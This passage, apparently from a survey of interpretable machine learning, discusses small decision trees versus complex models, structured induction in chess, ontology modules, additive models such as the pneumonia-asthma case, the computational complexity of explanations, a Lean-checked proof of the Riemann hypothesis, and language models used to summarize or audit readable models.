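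The method's weakness is that the doctor reads one model while the hospital uses another. On the medical tasks, the tree and the network agreed on 81 to 93% of test cases. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, where the tree gave a different answer from the network for nearly one patient in five. Rudin objects to explanations of this kind in general, because a reader can't tell which of them are wrong. The hospital could use the tree itself, but the accuracy figures above are for the network.

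The penalty also applies to average path length, not the number of leaves. Wu and colleagues chose this so that a tree could handle a few unusual patients in detail while staying quick for everyone else. It makes single cases easier to follow but doesn't ensure that anyone can read the whole tree. In a later paper, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) accept that in many fields no single small tree may match an accurate network, and they give each group of patients its own tree.

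### Many good models, some of them simple

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who worked on GOSDT and SPLIT, calls it a myth that people must give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data if it is carefully prepared.

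One argument for readable models is that they help people improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, different methods performed within 1% of each other. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. A benchmark that gives every method the same finished table can't measure this advantage.

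The *Rashomon set* is the collection of all models that are nearly as good as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. For decision trees, Babbar and colleagues define the set as all trees up to a given depth whose loss is within a small margin of the lowest.

In the bank's example with λ = 0.001, suppose the tree with seven leaves is the best, with a score of 0.102, and the margin is 0.005. The set then includes a tree with five leaves and 100 errors, which scores 0.105, and one with ten leaves and 96 errors, which scores 0.106. It excludes the tree with 31 leaves, which scores 0.111. The bank can choose among the trees in the set for other reasons, such as which one its clerks find most natural.

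The rough argument for simple models starts from the fact that, in many real tasks, chance or missing information limits how accurate any model can be. For example, if two applicants with the same record had different outcomes, no model can be right about both. Many different models then come close to the limit, and the more of them there are, the more likely at least one is simple.

Babbar and colleagues show that such sets can be large. For the bicycle data, their program found 380 trees and confirmed that 370 of them had a penalized error at most 0.01 above the best tree's. For the COMPAS data, it found 27. But they set λ to 0.02, so each leaf had to lower the error rate by two percentage points to be worth including. Their results therefore show that many small trees are about as good as the best small tree, but not whether any of them is as good as the best large model.

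The argument also fails when there is little noise and the true pattern is complicated. For the hall light with 20 switches, if all combinations of switch positions are equally common, a tree with 100 leaves is barely more accurate than a coin toss, and no small tree is nearly as accurate as the best model.

### How much accuracy a small model loses

Park and colleagues also ran XGBoost, a popular boosting program, so their results can serve as a rough test of Rudin's claim on ordinary tabular data. XGBoost averaged 0.865 in balanced accuracy, compared with 0.832 for their own single trees and 0.822 for CART's.

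The average hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | XGBoost | Best single tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank marketing | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Income of adults | 0.780 | 0.796 |
| Credit risk | 0.700 | 0.703 |
| Breast cancer | 0.973 | 0.947 |
| Spam email | 0.958 | 0.892 |
| Electricity prices | 0.912 | 0.793 |

A single tree beat XGBoost on six of the 21 datasets, so a complex model isn't always more accurate. But on several others the best tree was more than five points behind, and on electricity prices it was 12 points behind. The depth limit of four may explain some of these gaps, and a different kind of readable model might have done better. Rudin also recommends going back to improve the data after reading the model, which nobody did here.

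The benchmark in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is much larger, with 16 methods and 216 datasets, but it compares interpretable methods only with each other, so it can't show whether they match complex ones. The choice of interpretable method mattered more for predicting numbers than for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, additive models had a slight lead, and most other methods were too close to rank. This fits well with Rudin's claim that methods differ little. On the 137 datasets with numeric outcomes, additive models and short mathematical formulas clearly did best, while plain linear models and decision trees did much worse.

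Images are harder for small models because a single pixel means nothing on its own, as Fuseini and Alhassan Mumuni point out in a 2025 survey also called *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. A column called "income" means the same thing for every applicant, but a pixel may belong to a cat's ear in one photograph and to the sky in the next. If the cat moves slightly to the left, a tree that tests single pixels has to learn its shape again. The survey says that interpretable models are usually less accurate, but that simple models are competitive on simpler problems. Rudin accepts that neural networks have major advantages on images, and proposes building some forms of interpretability into them. The two sides therefore disagree less than the word "myth" suggests, and mostly about how many important problems are simple enough for simple models.

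Language has the same difficulty, since the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. People can sometimes avoid this by turning a text into a table. The spam dataset lists how often certain words and symbols appear in each email, and a single tree trained on it classifies most emails correctly. Nobody has found a tree or rule list that comes close to a neural network at predicting the next word of any text. OpenAI's sparse language models come closest to a small model for that task, but only their circuits for simple tasks were small enough to read.

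## Dividing a large model into readable parts

When no small model is accurate enough, people can try to divide a large one into parts they can read separately. This works if a reader can understand each part without knowing what is inside the others, so a division can be judged by how much information passes between its parts.

In a rule base of 1,000 rules, any two rules might affect each other, so a reader has 499,500 pairs to check. Suppose the rules are divided into 40 parts of 25, and each part passes only one named conclusion, such as "in arrears", to the others. The reader then has 300 pairs of rules to check within each part, or 12,000 in all, plus 780 pairs of parts. The total is 12,780, less than 3% of the original number. But if any rule can still use any other rule's conclusion, the reader has to check all 499,500 pairs, as before.

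NEOMYCIN and RIME divided rules that people had written. In the early 1980s, researchers in Edinburgh tried dividing models learned from data, and tested the idea on chess.

### The human window

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a chess program to a conference in Toronto. The program played king and rook against king and queen, choosing every move from a table of about four million positions. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the side with the queen, which wins with correct play, but they repeatedly failed to win. Michie (1984) recounts in *The Creative Computer* that they wanted to know the program's strategy, but the only available explanation for a move was that it was in the table.

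Donald Michie put such a table at one end of a scale, because it needs an enormous memory and almost no calculation. At the other end is a program given only the rules of chess, which works out every line of play and so needs little memory but an enormous amount of calculation. The program could print all its working, but nobody could take in a tree of a million positions. The *human window*, a phrase Catlett later borrowed, is the narrow range in between, where a person can manage both the memory and the calculation.

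In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino place a program in the window if people can both understand it and carry it out. People can understand the rules of chess, but they can't carry out the full search. They could look up a move in a table printed like a telephone directory, but they wouldn't understand why it was good. The masters in Toronto would have needed ideas such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and the table contained none.

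Michie was willing to give up some performance to stay inside the window. One of his reasons was that output fell at a Dutch steel mill after it installed automated controls in 1975. The operators didn't fully understand the control programs, so they stood back and intervened too late.

### Nine small trees instead of one

Being short doesn't put a model in the window. In 1977 Don Beal had written a correct program of only 48 rules for deciding whether a king and pawn beat a lone king, and people who inspected the rules could make nothing of them. Trees that programs learned from chess positions had the same fault. Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett therefore developed *structured induction*, in which an expert divides the problem before the program learns anything. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, describes the method:

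1. The expert lists the questions that matter most for deciding a position.
2. A programmer writes code for the questions that are simple enough. The expert splits each of the others into further questions, until the programmer can write code for all of them.
3. Starting at the bottom, the expert supplies example positions for one subproblem, and a program learns a small tree from them. The expert adds examples until the tree seems right.
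4. The finished tree gets a name, and the tree above it uses that name as a single test.

Shapiro's harder problem was an ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from becoming a queen, Black has a king and a rook, and White moves first. There are 209,718 legal positions, and the model has to say whether White can win. This is the tree at the top:

| Test, in order | If yes | Positions settled |
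| --- | --- | --- |
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Can Black exploit a simple delay to the pawn's promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Does Black have a good delayed skewer? | Not won | 101 |
| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

A skewer is an attack on a king that forces it to move and expose the piece behind it. A chess player can read this tree without knowing how the program detects a delayed skewer. Anyone who wants to know can open the delayed skewer tree, which has six tests.

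The full model had nine trees, none with more than seven tests. Shapiro gives their combined size as 108 nodes, counting both tests and end points. *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* (Gaines, 1995) gives 122, based on Shapiro's later book. When Shapiro had the program learn 50 single trees from the same basic questions without the expert's division, they averaged 95.6 nodes. Dividing the problem therefore made the model slightly larger in total, but it reduced the amount a person had to read at once from about 96 nodes to about 12. For the simpler ending with a king and pawn against a king, the division produced six trees of 7 to 20 nodes.

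The division also contained knowledge that the examples did not. With the division, 61 examples were enough to learn a model that was right about every position, while a single tree needed about 175. Single trees learned from the same 61 examples were right only 72% of the time and averaged 154 nodes. However, Shapiro estimated that a single tree took about 15% less time to run than the divided model.

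Shapiro never tested whether other people could read the trees, and the chess experts who approved of them had helped to make them. Better evidence comes from how quickly Shapiro could correct the model's errors, although Shapiro knew the model better than any other reader could. By the time a complete table of correct answers became available, the model was wrong about only 15 positions. Using a printed list of the questions applied to each position and their answers, Shapiro corrected all 15 errors in two hours. Errors of similar subtlety had earlier taken about 20 times as long to correct.

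Small trees don't guarantee short explanations. The commentary for one position ran to 19 questions. Danny Kopec, the chess master who supplied many of the examples, preferred a version with four facts and three conclusions, which left out every question that hadn't affected the outcome.

Gaines called the nine trees fairly difficult to understand separately and incomprehensible when combined, and replaced them with general rules that list their exceptions. A program that learned such rules directly from the data, without Shapiro's subproblems, produced much the same top-level structure. The benefit may therefore have come partly from the experts' choice of questions, which Gaines's program also used, and not only from the division into trees. Those questions also hide some complexity. The single test "Does the black rook attack a mating square safely?" took 41 statements of program code.

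### Programs that invent their own concepts

Structured induction takes a lot of an expert's time. By 1988, Michie and Hayes-Michie had reported ways to automate some of the structuring for chess endings in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*. Later programs invented intermediate concepts themselves. *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) compares this to a programmer moving repeated code into a separate function to avoid repetition or make the program easier to read.

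Inventing a concept can reduce the number of rules a program needs. Suppose a program is given only facts about who is whose mother or father, and has to learn a definition of "grandparent". Without a new concept, it needs four rules: a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. Great-grandparents take eight rules and great-great-grandparents 16. If the program invents the concept "parent", it needs two rules to define that concept and one more to define the relation, so three rules are enough in each case.

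Michie had set a demanding standard for such programs. What he called an ultra-strong learner would teach people what it had learned, so that they did better than if they had studied the data alone. In 2018, Stephen Muggleton, a former colleague of Shapiro's, and his co-authors tested a program called Metagol against this standard. Their participants could not learn a certain relation from examples, but they could apply it correctly when given the definition that Metagol had learned from examples. Some concepts are evidently hard for people to discover but easy to use once a person or program has written them down.

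The same group then found that such help can also make people play worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), people learned to play simple two-person games, some with the help of rules that a program had learned. Compared with people who learned alone, those given rules played significantly better if the rules met two conditions, which the paper calls the *cognitive window*, and significantly worse if the rules did not.

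*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) states both conditions. One is a limit on the number of possible rule sets a learner has to consider. Suppose each rule follows one of *m* templates, and has one conclusion and up to *j* conditions, each of which uses one of *p* concepts. There are then up to *m* × *p*¹⁺ʲ possible rules, and the number of possible sets of *n* rules is at most

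(*m* × *p*¹⁺ʲ)ⁿ.

With two templates, five concepts and two conditions, there are 250 possibilities for one rule, 62,500 for two and more than 15 million for three. The paper conjectures that an explanation does harm once this number is too large for working memory to manage. Each extra concept increases the number, so inventing concepts has a drawback as well as a benefit.

The other condition is that applying the explanation must take less mental work than solving the problem without it. Suppose a noughts and crosses player wants to win in two moves, with five squares still empty. Without a rule, the player may have to consider 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences of moves. With a rule such as looking for a move that creates two threats at once and leaves the opponent with none, the player has to check only five moves. But if spotting a "threat" took as long as playing out the sequences, the rule would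 have no advantage.

The experiments give some support to the cognitive window, which is a more exact version of Michie's human window. But they used small games and short rules, so they don't show how many concepts a person could learn in order to read a model with hundreds of parts. The 2022 paper found that people understood more when they met the concepts in order of increasing complexity, so a divided model may be easier to understand if people start with its simplest parts and work up to the most complex.

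Translating a program's rules into fluent English may not be enough for people to learn from them. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concluded that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing what to find out next.

### Modules that leave nothing out

Shapiro's experts had to judge where one subproblem ended and another began. For ontologies, a program can draw the boundary. The user chooses some terms, and the program extracts a *module*, here a subset of the axioms that is guaranteed to imply everything the whole ontology implies about those terms.

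The usual method relies on a property called locality. It works roughly like this:

1. Start with the chosen terms.
2. In each axiom, treat every term that isn't among them as an empty group.
3. If the axiom is now true whatever the chosen terms mean, leave it out. Otherwise, put it in the module and add all its terms to the chosen ones.
4. Repeat until nothing more goes in.

An editor of the ontology that classified the amputation of a finger as an amputation of the arm can choose the term "amputation of a finger" to find out why. The axiom that defines this term would become "an amputation of a finger belongs to an empty group", which is not automatically true, so the axiom goes into the module. This axiom mentions finger structures, which bring in the axiom that every finger structure is a hand structure. That brings in arm structures, and finally the faulty axiom about amputations of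 the arm. An axiom that every toe structure is a foot structure stays out, because it is automatically true if there are no toe structures.

The editor can then look for the fault in the module and ignore the rest of the ontology. The module contains every justification for the mistake, so breaking all of them removes the mistake from the whole ontology.

In 2008, Bernardo Cuenca Grau and colleagues extracted such a module for each concept in a version of SNOMED CT with about 255,000 concepts. The average module was 0.05% of the size of the ontology, or about 130 concepts, and the largest was 0.5%, or about 1,300. Modules can contain axioms that aren't needed, because for the richest ontology languages no program can always find the smallest module.

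The guarantee covers only what a program can derive from the module, so a person may still be unable to follow the module. A module of 130 concepts is far larger than anything in the experiments on trees and rules, and even four axioms about films produced a conclusion that is hard to see.

### Cyc's microtheories

Cyc's developers divided its assertions by hand into *microtheories*, groups of assertions that share the same assumptions. One microtheory can state that vampires don't exist, while another, about Bram Stoker's novel, states that Dracula is a vampire. The two don't conflict because Cyc doesn't combine them. Developers can also state an assumption such as "this is a work of fiction" once instead of repeating it in every rule.

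This keeps contradictory assertions apart, but a microtheory still inherits everything in the more general ones above it. Someone who reads only the assertions about *Dracula* will not see the inherited ones about people, castles and nightfall, which Cyc also uses to answer questions about the plot.

The boundaries between Cyc's contexts also depend on the judgment of the people who write the assertions. In 1998 Lenat proposed describing each context along 12 dimensions, including time, place, culture and topic. Someone who misjudges one of these may put an assertion where Cyc won't find it when it is needed. Unlike ontology modules, Cyc's contexts come with no proof that this can't happen.

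### One chart for each input

An additive model is already divided into one chart per input. Each chart shows how much every value of that input raises or lowers the result, and the model adds up one number from each chart. When the model predicts a probability, the sum is usually the logarithm of the odds, so adding a chart's number multiplies the odds by some factor.

Suppose a pneumonia model starts with the odds of death at 1 to 19, a risk of 5%. For an 80-year-old, the age chart multiplies the odds by 3, which raises the risk to about 14%. If the patient also has asthma, the asthma chart multiplies the odds by 0.7, which lowers the risk to about 10%. The asthma factor is the same for a 30-year-old, so a reader can study the asthma chart without looking at the age chart.

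In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A program that learned rules from the same data produced a rule that, surprisingly, gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying.

The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that sent these patients home because of their "low risk" would have denied them the care that kept them alive. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others like it that nobody could see.

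Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, with an additive model that had 46 inputs. The misleading effect of asthma was visible in its chart, and an editor could remove it by flattening the chart. The model was also slightly more accurate than a random forest, with an AUC of about 0.86 versus 0.85.

Flattening the chart after training is safer than deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model. Wheezing often accompanies asthma, so a model that couldn't use asthma might partly replace it with wheezing. That would spread the mistake across several charts and make it harder to notice. Each chart depends on which other inputs the model had during training, as the weight on vaccination does in Lipton's flu example.

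The charts also show what the model does but not why. It took medical knowledge to see that treatment caused the pattern in the asthma chart. A doctor who didn't know how hospitals handled these patients might have mistaken the pattern for a medical discovery.

### From 50 charts to 1,275

A careful reader could study a model's 50 charts, one for each input, in an afternoon. But separate charts can't represent an interaction between two inputs, such as a guarantor who helps only after a missed payment. Each interacting pair needs its own chart. Fifty inputs form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so charting all of them would bring the total to 1,275. Groups of three would add another 19,600.

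Programs therefore usually keep only the few pairs that improve predictions most. Even one pair makes the other charts harder to trust, because the same model can be written in more than one way. Suppose a guarantor adds 10 points if the applicant has missed a payment and no points otherwise. In one version of the model, the guarantor chart is flat and the pair's chart adds 10 points for applicants with both a guarantor and a missed payment. In another, the guarantor chart adds 10 points for any guarantor, and the pair's chart subtracts them if the applicant has missed no payments. Both versions give every applicant the same score, but someone who reads only the guarantor chart in the second will conclude that a guarantor always helps. Software can prevent this with a fixed rule that moves as much of the effect as possible either into the single charts or out of them, provided that the reader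 knows the rule.

### Where division fails

Some problems are hard to divide because their parts interact. Shapiro found a small example in the chess ending of king and pawn against king. White can win either by running the pawn to the far end or by getting the king to a strong square, and each plan had its own tree. In a few positions, Black can stop either plan but can't stop both with the same move. Each tree gave the correct result, that Black could stop its plan, but the combined model wrongly classified the position as a draw. A reader could not have found this fault by checking the trees one at a time, because neither tree contained it. Shapiro had to add a separate test, named "interfere", for these positions.

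In ontologies, strong interaction produces large modules. Cuenca Grau and colleagues also tested GALEN, a medical ontology with about 24,000 concepts and many more connections between them. Its modules averaged 3.5% of the ontology, and the largest contained about 30%, or 7,000 concepts. SNOMED CT is ten times as large as GALEN, yet its largest module was less than a fifth the size of GALEN's. How well an ontology divides therefore depends more on its connections than on its size.

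Division also fails when readers don't recognise the concepts that connect the parts. A program that invents the concept "parent" has no English word for it and may label it "p1". Muggleton and his co-authors tested this with family relations and found that anonymous names made rules harder to understand, apart from any difficulty caused by the rules' complexity. They also measured whether participants could name a concept meaningfully themselves and whether the name then helped them, as Fürnkranz and colleagues note. "Parent" is an easy case because everybody already has the concept. Other invented concepts may have no familiar name, and readers then have to learn them from their definitions, which took Lage's participants several seconds per concept even in tiny rule sets.

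Shapiro's subproblems had meaningful names because experts chose them, but a name can also mislead. In two of the example positions, White was already in checkmate. The model correctly answered "not won", but a student who read its explanation would have learned the wrong reason. The learning program had dropped the test for checkmate as unnecessary, so the model reached its answer through trees about other kinds of delay.

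Finally, a reader has to know which part to open. Shapiro's top-level tree helps because each answer either settles the position or leads to the next question, and the name of each test identifies the tree for that test. An ontology has no such starting point. An editor can extract the right module if they already suspect a problem with, for example, finger amputations. Otherwise they would have to go through 255,000 modules to find it.

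Large additive models have the same weakness. Caruana and colleagues built another one, with nearly 4,000 inputs, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. A program can sort the charts by how much they contribute to one patient's prediction, so that a doctor can read the top few. That would not reliably expose a mistake like the one about asthma, which affects a whole group of patients but may never rank near the top for the patients a doctor checks. Someone has to look at every chart. At a minute each, this takes less than an hour for 46 inputs and about 66 hours for 4,000. Researchers have begun to use language models for this kind of reading.

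## Getting answers from a model too large to read

People who can't read a whole model can still have a computer answer precise questions about it, such as which facts led to a refusal or whether missing a payment could ever help an applicant. The answer can be exact, but it covers only the question asked. A summary covers more of the model but leaves things out and may be wrong.

### Which conditions mattered

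A *sufficient reason* is a set of input values that fixes the model's answer whatever the other inputs are. Suppose an applicant with no missed payments and an income of 24,000 asks the bank for 4,000. The loan tree tests the payment record, the income and the size of the loan, and approves the loan. A clerk who reads out this path would give the low income as a reason for the approval. But the tree would have approved the loan with a higher income too, so the clean record and the small loan are a sufficient reason, and the income is redundant.

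A program can find redundant conditions like this:

1. Start with all the conditions on the path.
2. Drop one, and look for a leaf with a different answer that the remaining conditions don't rule out.
3. If there is such a leaf, put the condition back. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Do the same for every other condition.

When the program drops the income, neither refusal can apply, because one requires a missed payment and the other a loan of at least 5,000. When it drops the clean record, an applicant with a missed payment and no guarantor would be refused, so it restores that condition. It also restores the loan size. The remaining conditions are a minimal reason, meaning that removing any of them would leave the answer open.

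Longer paths can contain far more redundancy. In the tree for ten pairs of documents, a customer who lacks the first document of nine pairs but has both documents of the tenth follows a path of 11 tests, of which only the last two matter. If the customer instead has the first document of each of those nine pairs but lacks the second, the path has 20 tests, and again only the last two matter.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that even the smallest possible tree can include more tests on a path than are needed to explain the decision. Suppose a bank accepts anyone who has at least one of *m* documents. Whatever order the tree tests them in, a customer who has only the last one goes through all *m* tests, even though that document alone is a sufficient reason for accepting the customer.

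They also measured redundancy in trees learned from public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths in trees built by one learning program, IAI, had at least one redundant condition, compared with 46.9% for another, ITI. With IAI, the share was 86% for data on car ratings and zero for handwritten digits. In published examples of optimal sparse trees, the kind that programs such as GOSDT search for, 55 to 75% of paths had redundant conditions. One of those paths had five conditions, although two were enough.

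The largest savings came from deep trees. In a tree for thyroid disease, one path had 40 tests, but five or six inputs were enough to determine the answer. Part of this saving needs no special program, because ITI often tests the same input several times on one path, and anyone can merge tests such as "over 20" and "over 25".

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, people should not call decision trees interpretable. That seems too strong, since their own program took an average of only 0.06 seconds per IAI tree and 0.29 seconds per ITI tree to remove the redundancy. A clerk with a computer can read out the minimal reason instead of the path.

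But a decision can have many minimal reasons, just as a conclusion drawn from an ontology can have many justifications. Using data on insurance customers, Izza and colleagues found a path of ten tests with 39 minimal reasons, each using two to four inputs. A customer who brings none of the 20 documents has 1,024 minimal reasons for being refused, because each reason names one missing document from each of the ten pairs, and either document in a pair will do. A bank that has to give only one reason can pick the one least likely to cause a complaint.

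### The smallest change that would help

A refused applicant may care more about what would have changed the answer. A program can go through every leaf marked "approve" and count how many facts about the applicant would have to be different to reach it. For the applicant with a clean record, a guarantor and an income of 24,000 who asked to borrow 8,000, three leaves require only one change each: earning at least 30,000, borrowing less than 5,000, and having missed a payment.

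The last suggestion exposes the fault with the guarantor. A program that stopped at the first answer might have missed it. We can also ask about the whole tree, for example whether missing a payment can turn anyone's refusal into an approval. A computer can compare every pair of leaves in a moment, even if there are 500, but a person still has to think of the question.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of models by how hard such questions are for a computer to answer. In the table, "easy" means that computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, for example with its square. "Hard" means that no known method is fast for every model, and that none exists if P ≠ NP.

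| Question | Decision tree | Single neuron | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can changing at most *k* inputs change the answer? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Are these values a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* values? | Hard | Easy | Probably harder still |
| How many of the possible cases does the model approve? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

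Counting is easy for a tree because each case belongs to exactly one leaf. The loan tree uses four yes-or-no facts, which can combine in 16 ways. A leaf two tests deep covers four of these combinations and a leaf three tests deep covers two, so the three leaves marked "approve" cover 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. Counting can be harder for a single neuron, because a program may have to work out how many combinations of unequal weights reach the threshold, but it can closely approximate that number quickly.

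A program can easily find the shortest reason for a neuron's answer by ranking the inputs by how much they contribute and taking them from the top until the answer is fixed. In the committee vote, any 11 yes votes are a shortest reason. In a tree, removing conditions one by one gives a minimal reason but not always the shortest, because dropping one condition early may prevent the program from dropping two others later.

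These results support the common view that trees are easier to explain than neural networks, but they do not show that either trees or linear models are easier to explain overall. Barceló and colleagues also found that, for a restricted class of networks, the question about the smallest change is harder to answer with 36 layers than with six, assuming a further conjecture is true.

However, this comparison depends on the size of the model, because a question that is easy for a tree still takes longer on a larger tree. A tree can be far larger than a neuron that does the same job, as in the committee vote, so converting a neural network into a tree to make the questions easier doesn't help if the tree is enormous. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, which usually refers to what people can understand.

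### Short rules can be hard to question

If-then rules can be harder for a computer to explain than trees, even though they look at least as simple. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) analysed trees, rule sets, rule lists and ensembles of each. They found that even a minimal sufficient reason, which is easy to find for a single tree, is hard to find for a single rule set, however short its rules are.

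Sufficient reasons are hard to confirm in a rule base because rules can overlap or combine. Suppose a bank has one rule that approves anyone with a guarantor and a job, and another that approves anyone with a guarantor and no job. Having a guarantor is a sufficient reason for approval, although neither rule states this. To confirm a sufficient reason, a program has to make sure that the rules together cover every case that fits it. If 40 yes-or-no inputs are still open, there are about a trillion such cases. In a decision tree, the program only has to check the leaves.

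Ordyniak and colleagues then looked for conditions that make the hard questions manageable:

- For a single tree, a program can find the shortest reason by trying every combination of a few conditions. With 30 conditions to choose from, there are 4,060 combinations of three but about 30 million combinations of ten. No known method avoids this growth in general.
- For rule sets and rule lists, it helps to have few rules. Keeping each rule short isn't enough. The exception is the smallest change that would alter the answer, which a program can find efficiently in a single rule set if both the rules and the change are short.
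- For an ensemble of trees, it helps to have few trees and to keep each one small. Small trees alone don't help if there are many of them, which agrees with Bassan's results.

A computer may therefore be unable to reliably explain a rule base that nobody can read. Questions about a tree are easier to answer than questions about a rule base of the same size, but rewriting the rules as a tree could make the model enormous, as it did for the document pairs. All these results concern the worst case. Programs that solve logical problems can often handle large practical examples, so a bank with 1,000 rules might get its answers quickly, though this isn't guaranteed.

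### A proof of 17 million lines

A computer can also settle a question when its full working is too long for anyone to read. For example, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude, and made the proof public on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

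Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that there was no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code once, at ten seconds a line, would take one person about 24 working years.

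The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this:

- The formal statement in Mathlib correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had read it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
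- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no hidden assumption. A second, independently written checker went through the nearly 1.5 million declarations the theorems rely on and found no errors.

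No program can check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to read it. Mathlib's statement predates the proof, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it. Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis about related functions, and the formal statements of that hypothesis were new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through all the statements, a little over twenty lines in total, and considers what would happen without each clause. In two of the statements, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would make the statement false, because it would then cover actual exceptions.

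A statement that is too weak would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. For example, the function in the Riemann hypothesis is never zero at points whose "real part" is above 1. A statement covering only those points would be true and easy to prove, but would not be the Riemann hypothesis. A reader therefore has to inspect the twenty-odd lines and the definitions they use, but can leave the rest to the checkers.

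This establishes that the hypothesis is true without explaining why. Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who wrote on the day of the release that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. Rubinstein began a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. The guide's second draft has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright.

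A 76,000-line version of the proof followed on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. It is more than 200 times shorter, and reading it at ten seconds a line would take about five working weeks. Following the argument would take much longer, because a reader may accept each line without seeing the idea behind it, as MYCIN's readers found with its rules.

People can check a model in the same way if they can state precisely what they want from it. A bank can write "missing a payment never turns a refusal into an approval" in one line and have a program test it on any tree. But it can't define a good lending decision in twenty lines. Mathematicians agree on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis even though no one has proved it, but most models have no such statement to check them against.

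### Summaries in layers

When people don't yet know what to ask, they may want an overview instead. GraphRAG, which Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *From Local to Global* (2024), produces one for large collections of text by turning them into a graph:

1. A language model reads the documents and lists the people, places and other things in them, along with the relations between them.
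2. A clustering program divides the resulting graph into groups of closely connected nodes, and divides those into smaller groups.
3. The language model writes a summary of each group, using the summaries of the smaller groups inside it where necessary.
4. To answer a question, the language model drafts an answer from each summary at a chosen level and then combines the drafts.

A reader can start with a few summaries of the whole graph and open more detailed ones below them. This suits questions such as "what are the main themes?", which a reader can't answer from any single node. Nobody has to draw the graph either, which had more than 8,000 nodes for one test collection, a set of podcast transcripts.

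Edge and colleagues had another language model compare GraphRAG's answers with those of an ordinary system that looks up passages similar to the question. The judging model rated GraphRAG's answers more comprehensive in roughly three-quarters of the comparisons, though comprehensive answers can still be wrong.

Microsoft separately tested faithfulness with SelfCheckGPT, which has a language model answer the same question several times and treats claims that don't recur as suspect. GraphRAG did about as well as the ordinary system. SelfCheckGPT can catch random inventions but not a consistent mistake. If the language model misreads a document in step 1, the error goes into the graph, and every later answer may repeat it.

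Each layer of summary can also lose important facts. If every layer keeps 90% of them, three layers keep about 73%. Someone reading the top summary can't tell which facts are missing, though a reader with a particular question can look for them.

### A language model as the reader

Going through an additive model with 4,000 charts is too much work for most people. Benjamin Lengerich and colleagues proposed giving this work to a language model in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023). Their program turns each chart into text for the language model to describe, and the language model then summarizes the descriptions, so the whole additive model doesn't have to fit into one prompt. The language model can also use its general knowledge to point out charts that look wrong, such as one in which asthma appears to protect people from dying of pneumonia.

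The evidence is mainly examples from healthcare, which show that a language model can find such faults but not how often it misses them. The asthma case is also hard to learn from because it is famous, and a language model may have read about it. A stricter test would plant new faults in some of the charts, then count how many the language model found and how many sound charts it wrongly flagged.

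False alarms do little harm here. If the language model flags 50 charts out of 4,000, a doctor can review them in under an hour and dismiss the ones that are fine. But nobody will review a faulty chart that the model misses.

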